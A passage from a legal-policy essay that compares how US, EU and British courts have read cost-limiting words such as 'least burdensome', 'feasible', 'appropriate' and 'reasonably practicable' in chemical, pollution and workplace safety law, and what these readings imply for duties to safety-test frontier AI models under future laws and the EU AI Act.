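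Congress also dropped the trial-like hearings, though courts still ask whether substantial evidence supports a rule. Congress set deadlines for reviewing chemicals too, which EPA has mostly missed. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that, for the first ten chemicals, EPA completed the initial planning on time but missed all but one of the later deadlines.

In return, Democrats accepted broader preemption. If EPA finds that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk, states cannot restrict it on their own. Rothschild thinks this was a bad bargain, because an agency that wants to avoid regulating can assess the risk narrowly. During the first Trump administration, EPA reviewed the carcinogen 1,4-dioxane without counting exposure through air or water, reasoning that other laws covered them. It then found no unreasonable risk to the general population, although millions of Americans have the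 chemical in their drinking water.

That is a serious weakness, but Rothschild was writing before EPA issued its main bans under the new act. In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only raw asbestos known to enter the country (Bloomberg Law, *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit*, 2026). Two months later it issued a rule on the solvent methylene chloride that prohibited 40 of its 53 uses and put strict controls on the other 13 (Jones, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, 2026). EPA had banned no existing chemical in the 25 years before the reform, so the new wording seems to have mattered, though the deadlines and an administration that wanted to regulate probably did too.

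### The new rules in court

Courts can still strike down EPA's rules without the "least burdensome" requirement. On 15 September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit struck down the methylene chloride rule. Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*, reports that the court found errors of law and a lack of substantial evidence. The court also struck down the finding of unreasonable risk on which the rule depended. EPA therefore needs a valid risk finding before it has a duty to regulate, so it cannot simply replace the ban with a milder rule. Until EPA has that finding, companies do not have to follow the 2024 rule.

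The evidence standard can also work against an agency that does too little, whereas under a least burdensome requirement the main danger was doing too much. In July 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *Alaska Community Action on Tox v. USEPA* that EPA lacked substantial evidence for its decision not to further restrict the flame retardant decaBDE in recycling, waste disposal, wastewater and sewage sludge.

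The chrysotile ban has survived, but no court has ruled on whether it is lawful. Industry groups said it went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups said it did not go far enough. The industry briefs still relied on the 1991 decision and its least burdensome standard, according to *asbestos ban under fire* (2025), even though Congress had removed the phrase from the statute nine years earlier.

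The rule's prospects improved as the litigation went on. In 2025 EPA decided to reconsider it, but by the oral argument in 2026 the government was defending it. According to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), one of the groups that sued, a Justice Department lawyer told the judges that if EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ever ban a chemical. In May the industry groups dropped one of their three claims because the affected companies were already complying with the requirement at issue, so a win would no longer have helped them.

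On 19 November 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the rule. None of the groups had properly shown standing, meaning that the rule injured them or their members in a way that a court could remedy. EPA had not initially raised the point, but the judges did so themselves a few days before the argument.

*No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) calls this the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal. The ban is much narrower than the 1989 rule because most products had long stopped containing asbestos, and it does not cover the asbestos still in homes and schools. The judges declined to discuss what the methylene chloride decision means for future cases. The court that rejected the first ban has therefore not decided whether the 2016 wording would have been enough to uphold the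 second.

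## Pollution and workplace safety: "feasible", "best available" and "appropriate"

Congress clearly told EPA to compare burdens when it wrote "least burdensome" into the chemicals act. Many other safety statutes use only a word such as "feasible" or "appropriate", which leaves open whether an agency may weaken a rule because it costs too much. The Supreme Court decided five major cases on such words between 1980 and 2015. In one, it required proof of a significant risk before the question of cost arose. In the other four, it held in turn that an agency did not have to weigh costs against benefits, had to ignore costs, could weigh them, and had to give them some thought.

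### Benzene and "significant risk"

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires a standard for a toxic substance to be the one that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible" that no worker suffers material harm to health, even after a working life of exposure. It also defines a safety standard as a requirement "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". The court decided the first case on this definition, even though it looks like boilerplate.

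In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that sets these standards, cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures. OSHA had little evidence about exposures below 10 parts per million, but it presumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and it then set the lowest feasible limit. It estimated that the rule would require about $266 million of investment, roughly $200 million in first-year running costs and $34 million a year after that. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene, at very different costs per head:

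| Industry | Workers protected | Initial cost | Initial cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber manufacturing | 24,450 | $34 million | $1,390 |
| Petrochemicals | 552 | $21.9 million | $39,675 |
| Refineries that produce benzene | 300 | $24.6 million | $82,000 |

An appeals court struck down the limit because OSHA had not shown a reasonable relationship between its benefits and its costs. The Supreme Court upheld that result for a different reason. In the lead opinion in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), Justice Stevens relied on the definition of a standard. He reasoned that if a standard must be necessary to provide a safe workplace, OSHA must first find that the workplace is unsafe, and that "safe" does not mean free of all risk. OSHA therefore had to find a "significant risk" at the existing limit before it could consider what was feasible.

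Stevens illustrated the threshold with two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2 percent benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. Stevens left OSHA to draw the line within that million-fold range. OSHA did not need scientific certainty, and it could lean towards caution if reputable scientists supported its assumptions. But it had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, and industry did not have to prove that any level was safe.

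OSHA had not tried to show this. An industry witness had calculated that the lower limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the estimate without producing its own, which may have been a mistake, because the figure weakened the industry's case. If the same people stayed in their jobs for 45 years, two deaths every six years would add up to 15, or one worker in 2,000. That is far closer to the risk Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on than to the one he dismissed.

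The ruling only delayed the limit of 1 part per million. OSHA made the missing finding and imposed the limit again in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

The threshold had less support among the justices than its later influence suggests. Only Burger and Stewart joined the passage in which Stevens discussed the odds and the burden of proof. Powell joined most of the rest, but he would also have required OSHA to show that a rule's costs were reasonable in relation to its benefits. Rehnquist cast the fifth vote on a different ground. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, he found nothing in the text or history of the toxic-substances provision that gave the Labor Secretary enough guidance. Four justices dissented. OSHA still treated the threshold as binding and removed the automatic "lowest feasible level" from its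 cancer policy.

This kind of threshold would work badly for AI catastrophes if judges considered only the probability of harm. Stevens was describing one person's chance of dying. A one-in-a-million chance of an event that kills ten million people sounds insignificant on his scale, but it amounts to ten expected deaths. Legislators could avoid this problem by defining significant risk by both likelihood and severity.

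### Cotton dust and "feasible"

A year later, the justices had to decide what "feasible" meant in a case about cotton dust. Mill workers breathe in this dust, which can cause byssinosis, or "brown lung". At least 35,000 current and retired workers, about one in 12, had the worst form of the disease, which is irreversible and severely disabling.

OSHA limited the dust in yarn-making to 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The industry had proposed 500, and a union wanted 100. From data on how illness rose with exposure, OSHA estimated that about 25 percent of workers would develop at least the mildest grade of the disease at 500 micrograms, compared with about 13 percent at 200. OSHA rejected the union's figure because the industry did not have the technology to reach it. It put the total cost of compliance, including the cost of meeting weaker limits in other parts of the industry, at $656.5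 million.

In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), textile companies argued that OSHA had to show that the reduction in illness was worth the cost. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to three. Justice Brennan used the dictionary definition of "feasible" as "capable of being done". He wrote that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits by putting workers' health above every consideration except those that made it unachievable. OSHA therefore did not have to compare costs with benefits, and a standard that struck a different balance from the one Congress chose would have been inconsistent with the statute.

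On this reading, cost can still limit a safety rule, but only if it makes compliance infeasible. OSHA set the dust limits according to what each part of the industry could achieve. An individual mill had four years to comply, and could avoid installing ventilation or changing its work practices only to the extent that it proved these infeasible. Under similar wording, a start-up facing a $15 million test would have to show that it could not run the test, not just that the test was poor value.

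All four benzene dissenters joined the cotton dust majority, and Stevens supplied the fifth vote. The statute had not changed, but the evidence was much better. OSHA had expressly found that cotton dust was a significant hazard, and could estimate how much illness its limit would prevent.

Strong wording can also restrain an agency that has second thoughts. After the argument, the Labor Secretary asked the justices to set aside the appeals court's judgment, which had largely upheld the rule, and return the record to the department for further consideration. The justices refused and upheld the main limits. But they rejected a requirement that mills protect the pay of workers who moved to other jobs because they could not wear respirators. OSHA had not explained how this requirement related to health and safety.

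The "significant risk" threshold still kept some workers from getting stricter dust limits. A U.S. Department of Justice brief describes the case of cottonseed oil mills, whose limits an appeals court had sent back to OSHA. Medical experts agreed that the dust there had some of the biological activity of textile-mill dust. But in 1985 the Labor Secretary found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower limits could substantially reduce, so these workers remained under the older, weaker limit. The experts had unanimously recommended medical checks, partly to gather the missing evidence.

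Stevens had similarly suggested in the benzene case that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests below its exposure limit, then lower the limit if the results were bad. An AI law could likewise require developers to report incidents and test results for models that do not yet justify stricter duties. Regulators would then have some evidence if they later had to prove a significant risk.

### Air standards without regard to cost

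Under the Clean Air Act, EPA sets national air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with an "adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets these standards. Eight justices joined that part of the opinion, and Justice Breyer agreed with the result.

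Justice Scalia's opinion for the Court relied heavily on the rest of the act. Congress had often told EPA in other provisions to consider cost, so he refused to infer the same permission from a provision about health. He wrote that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it does not alter the basics of a regulatory scheme in vague or minor provisions. He also thought that cost had so much potential to cancel out conclusions drawn from the health evidence that Congress would surely have mentioned it if it wanted EPA to consider it. States could still consider cost when they chose how to meet the standards.

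This wording protects a safety duty more than "feasible" does. Under the cotton dust test, an agency cannot require more than is achievable, whereas EPA could set an air standard before anyone knew how some cities would meet it.

### Fish and the "best technology available"

The Harvard Law Review's *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper* (2009) reports that scholars had debated whether the cotton dust and air quality cases reflected a general presumption against cost–benefit analysis. The Court gave that idea little support when it considered power plant cooling systems.

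Many plants draw in river or sea water, killing fish and shellfish that get stuck against the intake screens or pass into the machinery. The Clean Water Act requires these intakes to reflect "the best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact". In 2004 EPA issued rules for more than 500 existing plants, whose intakes trapped or sucked in over 3.4 billion aquatic organisms a year. The most protective option it considered was closed-cycle cooling, which reuses the same water. EPA had held large new plants to that standard, but it chose a cheaper mix of technologies for existing ones:

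| | Closed-cycle cooling | The rule EPA chose |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths at the intake screens | up to 98% | 80–95% |
| Cost per year | at least $3.5 billion | $389 million |

A plant could also get an exemption if its costs would be "significantly greater than the benefits", but it still had to come as close to the standard as practicable.

Environmental groups and several states sued. The appeals court held that EPA could consider whether the industry could reasonably bear a cost, and could look for the cheapest way to reach a given result. But EPA could not accept a worse result on the grounds that the better one was not worth the money.

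The U.S. Supreme Court's *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper, Inc.* (2009) reversed that ruling. Justice Scalia, again writing for the majority, accepted that the appeals court's reading was plausible, but said that the "best" technology could also be the most efficient one and that "minimize" did not have to mean reducing harm as far as possible. Elsewhere in the act, Congress had called for the "drastic minimization" of paperwork, and "drastic" would add nothing if minimizing were already absolute. Even the challengers conceded that EPA need not make companies spend billions to save one more fish.

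Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 decision, judges accepted EPA's and other agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous statutes, even if they would have read the statutes differently.

Scalia also had to distinguish his own opinion in the air quality case, in which the lack of any reference to cost had counted against EPA. The Clean Water Act contained several other "best technology" tests, and Congress had given instructions about cost for each of them except the one on water intakes:

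| Test | What EPA must consider |
|---|---|
| "best practicable control technology" | Total cost in relation to benefits |
| "best conventional pollutant control technology" | Whether the relationship between costs and benefits is reasonable |
| "best available technology economically achievable" | The cost of the reduction |
| "best available demonstrated control technology" | The cost of the reduction |
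| "best technology available" (water intakes) | No list of factors |

The three dissenters thought Congress had left out cost–benefit analysis on purpose. Scalia answered that the intake provision listed no factors at all, so if omission meant prohibition, EPA could not consider anything. He was less convincing on the cotton dust case, which he said had decided only that OSHA did not have to weigh costs against benefits, not that it was forbidden to. But Brennan had also written in that case that a standard reflecting a different balance would be inconsistent with the statute.

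The justices also disagreed about the benefits. EPA valued the benefits of its rule at $83 million a year, about a fifth of the cost. Justice Stevens pointed out in dissent that this figure covered only the species that people catch for sale or sport, which made up 1.8 percent of the affected fish and shellfish. An earlier EPA estimate that tried to value all aquatic life came to $735 million. The rule's benefits exceed its cost only under the earlier estimate. Both estimates are far below the $3.5 billion cost of closed-cycle cooling, so EPA might have rejected that option using either one.

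Breyer agreed that EPA could compare costs and benefits, but thought the act's sponsors wanted to limit such comparisons. They feared that formal analysis would delay rules and give too much weight to whatever was easy to measure. They also hoped that strict rules would push companies to invent cheaper equipment.

For 30 years EPA had excused only costs "wholly disproportionate" to the benefit, a standard close to the British test of gross disproportion. Breyer wanted EPA either to keep that standard or to properly explain its switch to "significantly greater". The difference could matter a good deal. If a $15 million AI test prevented an expected $5 million of harm, its cost would probably be significantly greater than its benefit, but less clearly wholly disproportionate to it.

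### Mercury and "appropriate"

In *Entergy*, the Supreme Court allowed EPA to consider cost. Six years later, EPA declined to consider cost at the start of a rulemaking, and the Court held that it had to.

For most large industrial sources of hazardous air pollutants, the Clean Air Act requires regulation once emissions pass a set amount. Congress treated power plants differently because it expected other rules, such as those on acid rain, to reduce their emissions somewhat. EPA had to study the remaining danger and regulate the plants only if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". EPA made that finding in 2000 and reaffirmed it in 2012, when it issued limits on mercury and other pollutants. It reasoned that the emissions were dangerous, that controls existed and that other rules would not solve the problem. It said cost was irrelevant to this first decision.

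EPA had nonetheless estimated the costs and benefits in a separate analysis:

| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Cost to power plants | $9.6 billion |
| Measured benefits of cutting hazardous pollutants | $4–6 million |
| Measured benefits once indirect ones are included | $37–90 billion |

The indirect benefits came from cuts the rule would also make in fine particles and sulphur dioxide, which the hazardous-pollutant programme did not cover. With these included, the benefits were roughly four to nine times the costs. Without them, the costs were at least 1,600 times the measured benefits, although EPA could not put a value on all of mercury's effects.

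In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), five U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled against EPA. Scalia wrote that "appropriate" is a broad word that naturally covers every relevant factor, including cost. He compared EPA to someone who decides that buying a Ferrari is appropriate without considering the price, planning to think about cost later when choosing the sound system. He said the air quality case was different because "requisite to protect the public health" was a much narrower criterion.

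The ruling required fairly little of EPA. The agency had to consider cost before deciding to regulate, but it did not have to put a monetary value on every advantage and disadvantage. The majority did not decide whether indirect benefits count, because EPA had not relied on them in making its finding. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court Holds Unlawful EPA's Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* therefore told clients that EPA could still consider them.

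Justice Kagan wrote for the four dissenters that EPA had considered cost throughout the later stages. The agency based the minimum limits on what the cleanest 12 percent of comparable plants already achieved, and it grouped plants so that each had to match only similar ones. With one narrow exception, it rejected stricter limits as not cost-effective. The rule would prevent up to 11,000 early deaths a year. Scalia replied that the minimum limits applied whatever they cost, so nothing guaranteed that the later stages would keep costs in line with benefits.

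Kagan did agree that, unless Congress indicates otherwise, an agency must take cost into account in some way before it imposes a significant burden. In the air quality case, by contrast, the justices expected Congress to mention cost if it wanted EPA to consider it. Legislators who want a regulator to ignore cost would now be wise to say so in the statute.

### The mercury limits after 2015

The industry's victory came too late to affect the plants much. The main deadline had passed in April 2015, two months before the decision, and by then most plants had installed controls, switched fuels or closed. The appeals court left the limits in force while EPA considered cost. In 2016 EPA concluded that regulation was still appropriate.

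EPA withdrew the finding in 2020 under President Trump but kept the limits. Under President Biden, it restored the finding in 2023 and tightened some of the limits in 2024. In 2025, with Trump back in office, EPA set out to undo the 2024 changes and return to the 2012 limits. The arguments of the 2020s have therefore been mostly about whether to go beyond the rule that EPA unsuccessfully defended in court in 2015.

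A similar defeat in court might do more damage to an AI testing rule. Most of the expense of pollution controls comes upfront, so a plant that has already bought them saves less by winning. A developer pays for safety tests again with every new model, and could stop testing as soon as it won.

### Who decides what the words mean

*Entergy* depended on judges accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of a statute, even if it was not the best one. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told federal judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They can consider the agency's view, especially if it is long-standing and consistent, but it does not bind them. In his separate opinion in the mercury case, Justice Thomas had already questioned whether the Constitution allowed such deference.

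The Court added that it was not reopening earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*, so EPA may still weigh costs and benefits for water intakes. But if a new AI law required the "best available" safety testing, *Entergy* would be a weaker guide than it seems, because Scalia held only that EPA's reading was reasonable. A judge today would have to choose between a reading that allows cost-benefit analysis and the stricter one that Scalia called plausible. The cotton dust case is a firmer precedent because Brennan interpreted "feasible" himself, three years before *Chevron*.

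The end of deference can also protect a strong duty from a reluctant agency, though people often describe it as a defeat for regulators. Courts now defer no more to an agency that wants to read a cost exception into "feasible" than to one that wants to make a rule stricter.

The justices also recognised that Congress can deliberately leave a choice to an agency, and gave "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples of words that may do so. Judges would then mainly check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned sensibly. The drawback is that an agency can reverse its conclusion under a new president, as EPA did with the mercury finding, even though the statutory wording has not changed.

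If a federal AI law made an exception for "unduly burdensome" tests without defining the phrase, federal judges would probably have the final say on what it means, even if an agency had published guidance. If Congress wanted an agency to set the threshold, it would need to grant that power clearly. State courts follow their own rules on deference to agencies when they interpret state AI laws, because *Loper Bright* interpreted a federal statute on agency procedure.

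### How strong each wording is

The wordings that protected a duty best named one goal and left little room to trade it away. We can see the difference by applying each of them to the ten-week, $15 million test:

| Wording | Role of cost | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| "requisite to protect the public health" | None when the agency sets the standard | The developer owes it if safety requires it |
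| "to the extent feasible" | Matters only if it makes the measure unachievable | The developer owes it unless it cannot be done |
| "best technology available" | The agency may weigh it | The agency may accept a cheaper test that works slightly less well |
| "appropriate" | The agency must consider it before regulating | The agency must first consider whether testing is worth the cost |

These are readings of particular statutes, and a court could read the same words differently in an AI law. The surrounding provisions made a large difference in every case. In the benzene case, OSHA had one of the stronger wordings, "to the extent feasible", but was still delayed nine years because a definition elsewhere in the act said "reasonably necessary or appropriate". An AI bill with a firm testing duty could have the same problem if it defined "safety test" to include only "reasonable" or "appropriate"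 measures.

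## Proportionality in European and British law, and in the EU AI Act

US judges in the pollution and workplace cases had to infer from words such as "feasible" or "appropriate" whether cost mattered at all. Cost nearly always matters in EU law, because proportionality is a general principle that binds the EU's institutions even when a statute does not mention it. But judges apply the principle leniently to legislators and more strictly to employers who invoke it as an excuse. British safety law is stricter with employers than EU law is, and requires them to take a precaution unless it would cost far more than it is worth.

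### A ban on hormones

The standard version of the test comes from the European Court of Justice's *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), usually called *Fedesa* after the animal-medicine federation that brought the case. In 1988 the Council, in which national ministers vote on EU laws, banned the use of five hormones in livestock. Manufacturers said that scientific evidence showed the hormones were safe. According to the Court, a ban on an economic activity has to pass three steps:

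1. It must be suitable, meaning that it can achieve its aim.
2. It must be necessary. If several suitable measures exist, the authority has to choose "the least onerous".
3. It must not be excessive, so its disadvantages cannot be out of proportion to its aims.

A duty to test AI models for ten weeks would be suitable if the tests could find dangerous abilities, and necessary if no lighter measure would find them as well. It would not be excessive if the danger justified the time and the $15 million cost. The manufacturers in *Fedesa* attacked the hormone ban at every step:

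| Step | The manufacturers' argument | The Court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Inspectors could not enforce the ban, and a black market would grow | Other controls existed, and a partial ban might not prevent a black market either |
| Necessary | Information and advice would calm consumers | The Council could conclude that information and labels would not protect health and remove trade barriers |
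| Not excessive | Traders would lose a great deal of money | The aims justified even "substantial negative financial consequences" |

The second step is almost the same as the "least burdensome" requirement that a US court used to overturn the asbestos ban a year later. EPA lost that case largely because it had not calculated what milder measures would achieve. The Council won without any such calculation, because the European judges asked only whether the hormone ban was "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. They also declined to examine the evidence that the hormones were safe. Disagreement among national authorities about the danger was enough for the Council to act. A safety rule can therefore survive a least burdensome requirement, and much depends on how far judges trust the body that chose the measure.

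In *Fedesa*, the Court tied this leniency to the Council's wide powers over farming. EU judges have since extended it to other fields in which legislators make political choices and complex technical assessments. In November 2025 the EU's General Court, which usually hears companies' challenges to EU decisions first, applied it in a case brought by Amazon. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms with more than 45 million EU users to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. Amazon argued that marketplaces like its own posed no such risks and that the duties restricted its freedom to do business. The judges accepted that the duties could be expensive, but held that legislators could reasonably regard such large platforms as a risk.

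EU judges look more closely at laws that seriously intrude on personal rights. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications. The court acted to protect customers' privacy, not to save the companies money, so the case would not help a developer who mainly objected to the cost of testing.

### Employers who plead a "disproportionate burden"

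An EU directive of 2000 requires employers to accommodate disabled workers unless this would impose a "disproportionate burden". The duty resembles the American one. Under the directive's preamble, judges should consider the financial and other costs, the organisation's size and resources, and whether public money is available. A burden is not disproportionate if the country's existing disability policies sufficiently offset it.

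Two Danish women brought the leading case, often called *HK Danmark* after their union. *Ring and Skouboe Werge* (European Court of Justice, 2013) held that shorter working hours can be a form of accommodation, and left the Danish court to decide whether shorter hours would burden the employers too much. One of the women, Ms Ring, had constant back pain, and the housing company that employed her dismissed her after several absences. In its guidance to the Danish court, the European Court of Justice (2013) noted that the company had advertised a 22-hour-a-week office job immediately after dismissing her, and that nothing in the file showed she could not have done it. An employer that is recruiting for a part-time job will struggle to argue that allowing shorter hours is too great a burden.

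In *HR Rail* (2022), the European Court of Justice extended the duty to moving a worker to a different job. A trainee on the Belgian railways maintained tracks until he needed a pacemaker, which the electromagnetic fields on the line could disrupt. The company moved him to a warehouse, then dismissed him in September 2018 because only permanent staff had a right to reassignment. The Court held that an employer must offer such a worker another job he can do, unless that would be a disproportionate burden. The employer need not create a post if there is no vacancy. The Court added that the trainee's time in the warehouse might be relevant to whether reassignment would be a disproportionate burden.

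In both cases, the Court of Justice left national judges to decide whether the burden was disproportionate. A Danish ruling shows how demanding those judges can be. Kliemt.blog's *Danish high court takes a strict line on redeployment for disabled person* (2025) describes a social worker at a Copenhagen hospital who could no longer work 20 hours a week and asked for ten. Her employer, the Capital Region of Denmark, argued that it should only have to look for vacancies in her own centre, which had about 1,700 staff, and that searching the whole region, with more than 40,000 employees, would be a disproportionate burden. Denmark's Supreme Court ruled that the region had not proved that either the wider search or giving her a vacant ten-hour job in another centre would have been disproportionate. She received nine months' salary.

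The region had to prove the burden and lost because it offered too little evidence, much as the US Treasury did in the banknote case. It also tried and failed to limit the comparison to one part of the organisation. A developer that cited only its European subsidiary's budget would probably meet the same objection.

### Britain's "reasonably practicable"

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure its employees' health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". The phrase has not become an easy excuse, even though almost any precaution can seem impractical to the person paying for it. The main reason is how judges had interpreted the phrase in an earlier mining case.

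In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in its mines, but the Court of Appeal looked at the risk in that particular place. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), still relies on the court's definition of "reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the definition, which requires the owner to compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes the duty only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk "insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as meaning the same as the words of the act.

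According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not. Between these extremes, the presumption is that the employer takes the precaution, even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth.

Breaking the duty is a crime, yet section 40 of the act makes the accused prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This is unusual, because prosecutors normally have to prove every part of a crime. Poor evidence about cost or risk therefore counts against the employer, who usually knows more about both than the prosecutor.

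The British government told EU judges in 2006 that its courts assess the sacrifice required of an employer objectively, without considering the employer's finances. EU disability law does consider the employer's resources. Applied to AI, the British approach would be harder on start-ups, which would have to run the same $15 million test as a company with billions in revenue. It would help large developers if the test was of little use, because they would not have to run it just because they could afford to.

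### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission, which enforces EU law, thought the British wording was too weak. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", and its preamble adds that safety should not be subordinate to "purely economic considerations". Britain and Ireland had asked for the words "reasonably practicable" during negotiations, but the other governments refused. The Commission first complained to Britain in 1997 and sued in 2005.

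The European Court of Justice ruled against the Commission in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), finding that the directive did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault. The Commission had conceded that employers do not have to remove all risk, and that some risks are too small to need any precautions. It therefore could not explain what the directive required that British law did not.

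The judges dismissed the case because the Commission had not proved it, and did not hold that gross disproportion was always compatible with the directive. But the ruling shows how hard it is to defend an absolute duty. Even the Commission admitted that it did not want employers to prevent every risk at any price, so it needed some limit of its own.

Britain also told the Court that it had long had one of the lowest numbers of workplace accidents in the EU. A government defending its own law will choose favourable figures, and accident rates depend on many things, such as how many people work in mines and factories. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the qualifier had made the duty ineffective.

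### How much disproportion is "gross"

British courts have not said how far cost must exceed benefit to be grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula either, but its cost–benefit guidance for inspectors gives rules of thumb that its nuclear safety division took from a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. For risks to workers, a precaution may cost up to three times its benefit before the employer can refuse it. For risks to the public, the factor is 2 if the risk is low and 10 if it is high.

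Suppose a factory could install a £3 million barrier against an explosion that would kill 150 people. The chance of the explosion is one in 10,000 a year, the barrier would last 20 years and would remove the danger completely. Over its lifetime it would prevent 150 × 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.3 deaths on average. If a life is worth £2 million and we ignore discounting, the benefit is £600,000, or a fifth of the cost. These figures are invented, but the factors are the regulator's:

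| Rule | Most the company must spend | Does it owe the barrier? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cost–benefit analysis | £0.6 million | No |
| Low risk to the public (factor 2) | £1.2 million | No |
| Risk to workers (factor 3) | £1.8 million | No |
| High risk to the public (factor 10) | £6 million | Yes |

The company must provide the barrier only if the regulator classes this as a high risk to the public, so in a real case much of the argument would be about that classification. HSE says the factor should rise with both the risk to each individual and the severity of a major accident.

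The same arithmetic applies to a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe that kills ten million people. At $10 million a life, the ten expected deaths are valued at $100 million. Under ordinary cost–benefit analysis, a developer would have to run the $15 million test only if it removed at least 15 percent of the risk. With a factor of 10, removing 1.5 percent would be enough.

Nobody can measure the effect of a safety test that precisely. Such uncertainty counted against the regulator in the US asbestos case, but under the British rule it would mostly count against the developer, who would have to show that the benefit was tiny. HSE also expects companies to check whether the answer changes under different assumptions, particularly if they are using the analysis to avoid a precaution.

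HSE also gives future benefits more weight than the American court did. HSE discounts costs at 3.5 percent a year but health and safety benefits at an effective rate of only 1.5 percent, because people value safety more as they grow richer. At that rate, a death prevented 30 years from now counts as about 0.64 of a death prevented today, compared with 0.4 at the 3 percent rate EPA used for asbestos.

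In most cases, though, inspectors don't calculate whether the cost of a precaution is justified by the risk. They compare what the employer does with recognised good practice, and a company may not use cost–benefit analysis to justify doing less. Relying on good practice is a weakness when the technology is new. HSE tells its staff that a high standard does not become reasonably practicable just because a few employers have adopted it, and that a company may drop a stricter standard it set for itself. If an AI regulator took the same view, three leading developers could all run the ten-week test without the fourth being obliged to. To require it, the regulator would have to evaluate the test and recognise it as good practice, or else argue from first principles by comparing its cost with the risk.

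### Where the AI Act limits a duty

The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, uses words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate" in dozens of places, and many of these uses do not limit a duty. The main duties for frontier developers are in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

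| Provision | Qualifier | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55: evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, secure the model | Evaluations must reflect "the state of the art"; security must be "adequate" | The content of the duty, with no exception for cost |
| Article 9: reduce the risks of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring | As far as "technically feasible" | Limits the duty, without mentioning cost |
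| Article 50: mark AI-generated content | As far as "technically feasible", considering the costs of implementation | Limits the duty, partly by cost |
| Code of practice: assess and reduce systemic risks | "Proportionate" to the risks; "appropriate" safeguards | Adjusts the effort to the danger |
| Article 17: quality management for high-risk systems | "Proportionate" to the size of the organisation | Relief for small firms |
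| Article 93: Commission orders to developers of general-purpose models | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Limits the regulator |
| Article 101: fines on those developers | "Effective, proportionate and dissuasive" | The size of the penalty |

A developer of a frontier model therefore has no general defence that a safety evaluation costs too much. It could argue that a particular test is not part of the state of the art, but its competitors' practice would be important evidence, as other countries' banknotes were in the case against the US Treasury.

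Article 50 mentions cost separately from technical feasibility, which suggests that "technically feasible" in Article 9 does not include cost. A judge could then read Article 9 much as the US Supreme Court read "feasible" in the cotton dust case, or even more strictly. But Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through design, development or technical information. Companies could use the word "reasonably" to argue that a risk is outside the article altogether, just as American employers argued about "reasonable" accommodation instead of undue hardship.

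The code's main safety qualifier follows from Article 56 of the act, which requires measures against systemic risk to be proportionate to the risks, considering their severity and probability. The code defines "appropriate" measures essentially as those that are suitable and necessary to deal with the risk, which are the first two steps of the *Fedesa* test. The definition leaves out the third step, under which a developer could argue that a necessary safeguard was still too expensive. The separate copyright chapter calls for "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against infringing output, which gives developers somewhat more room.

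The relief for small firms is fairly narrow. Under Article 17, a small company can have a simpler quality-management system but must still reach the level of protection the act requires. The act's preamble goes further and says that compliance by providers of general-purpose models should take account of their size and should not be excessively expensive for small companies. A preamble can help judges interpret an article, but it can't add an exception to it. Relief for small firms would in any case be of little use to a company with billions in revenue.

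### Enforcement and delay in 2026

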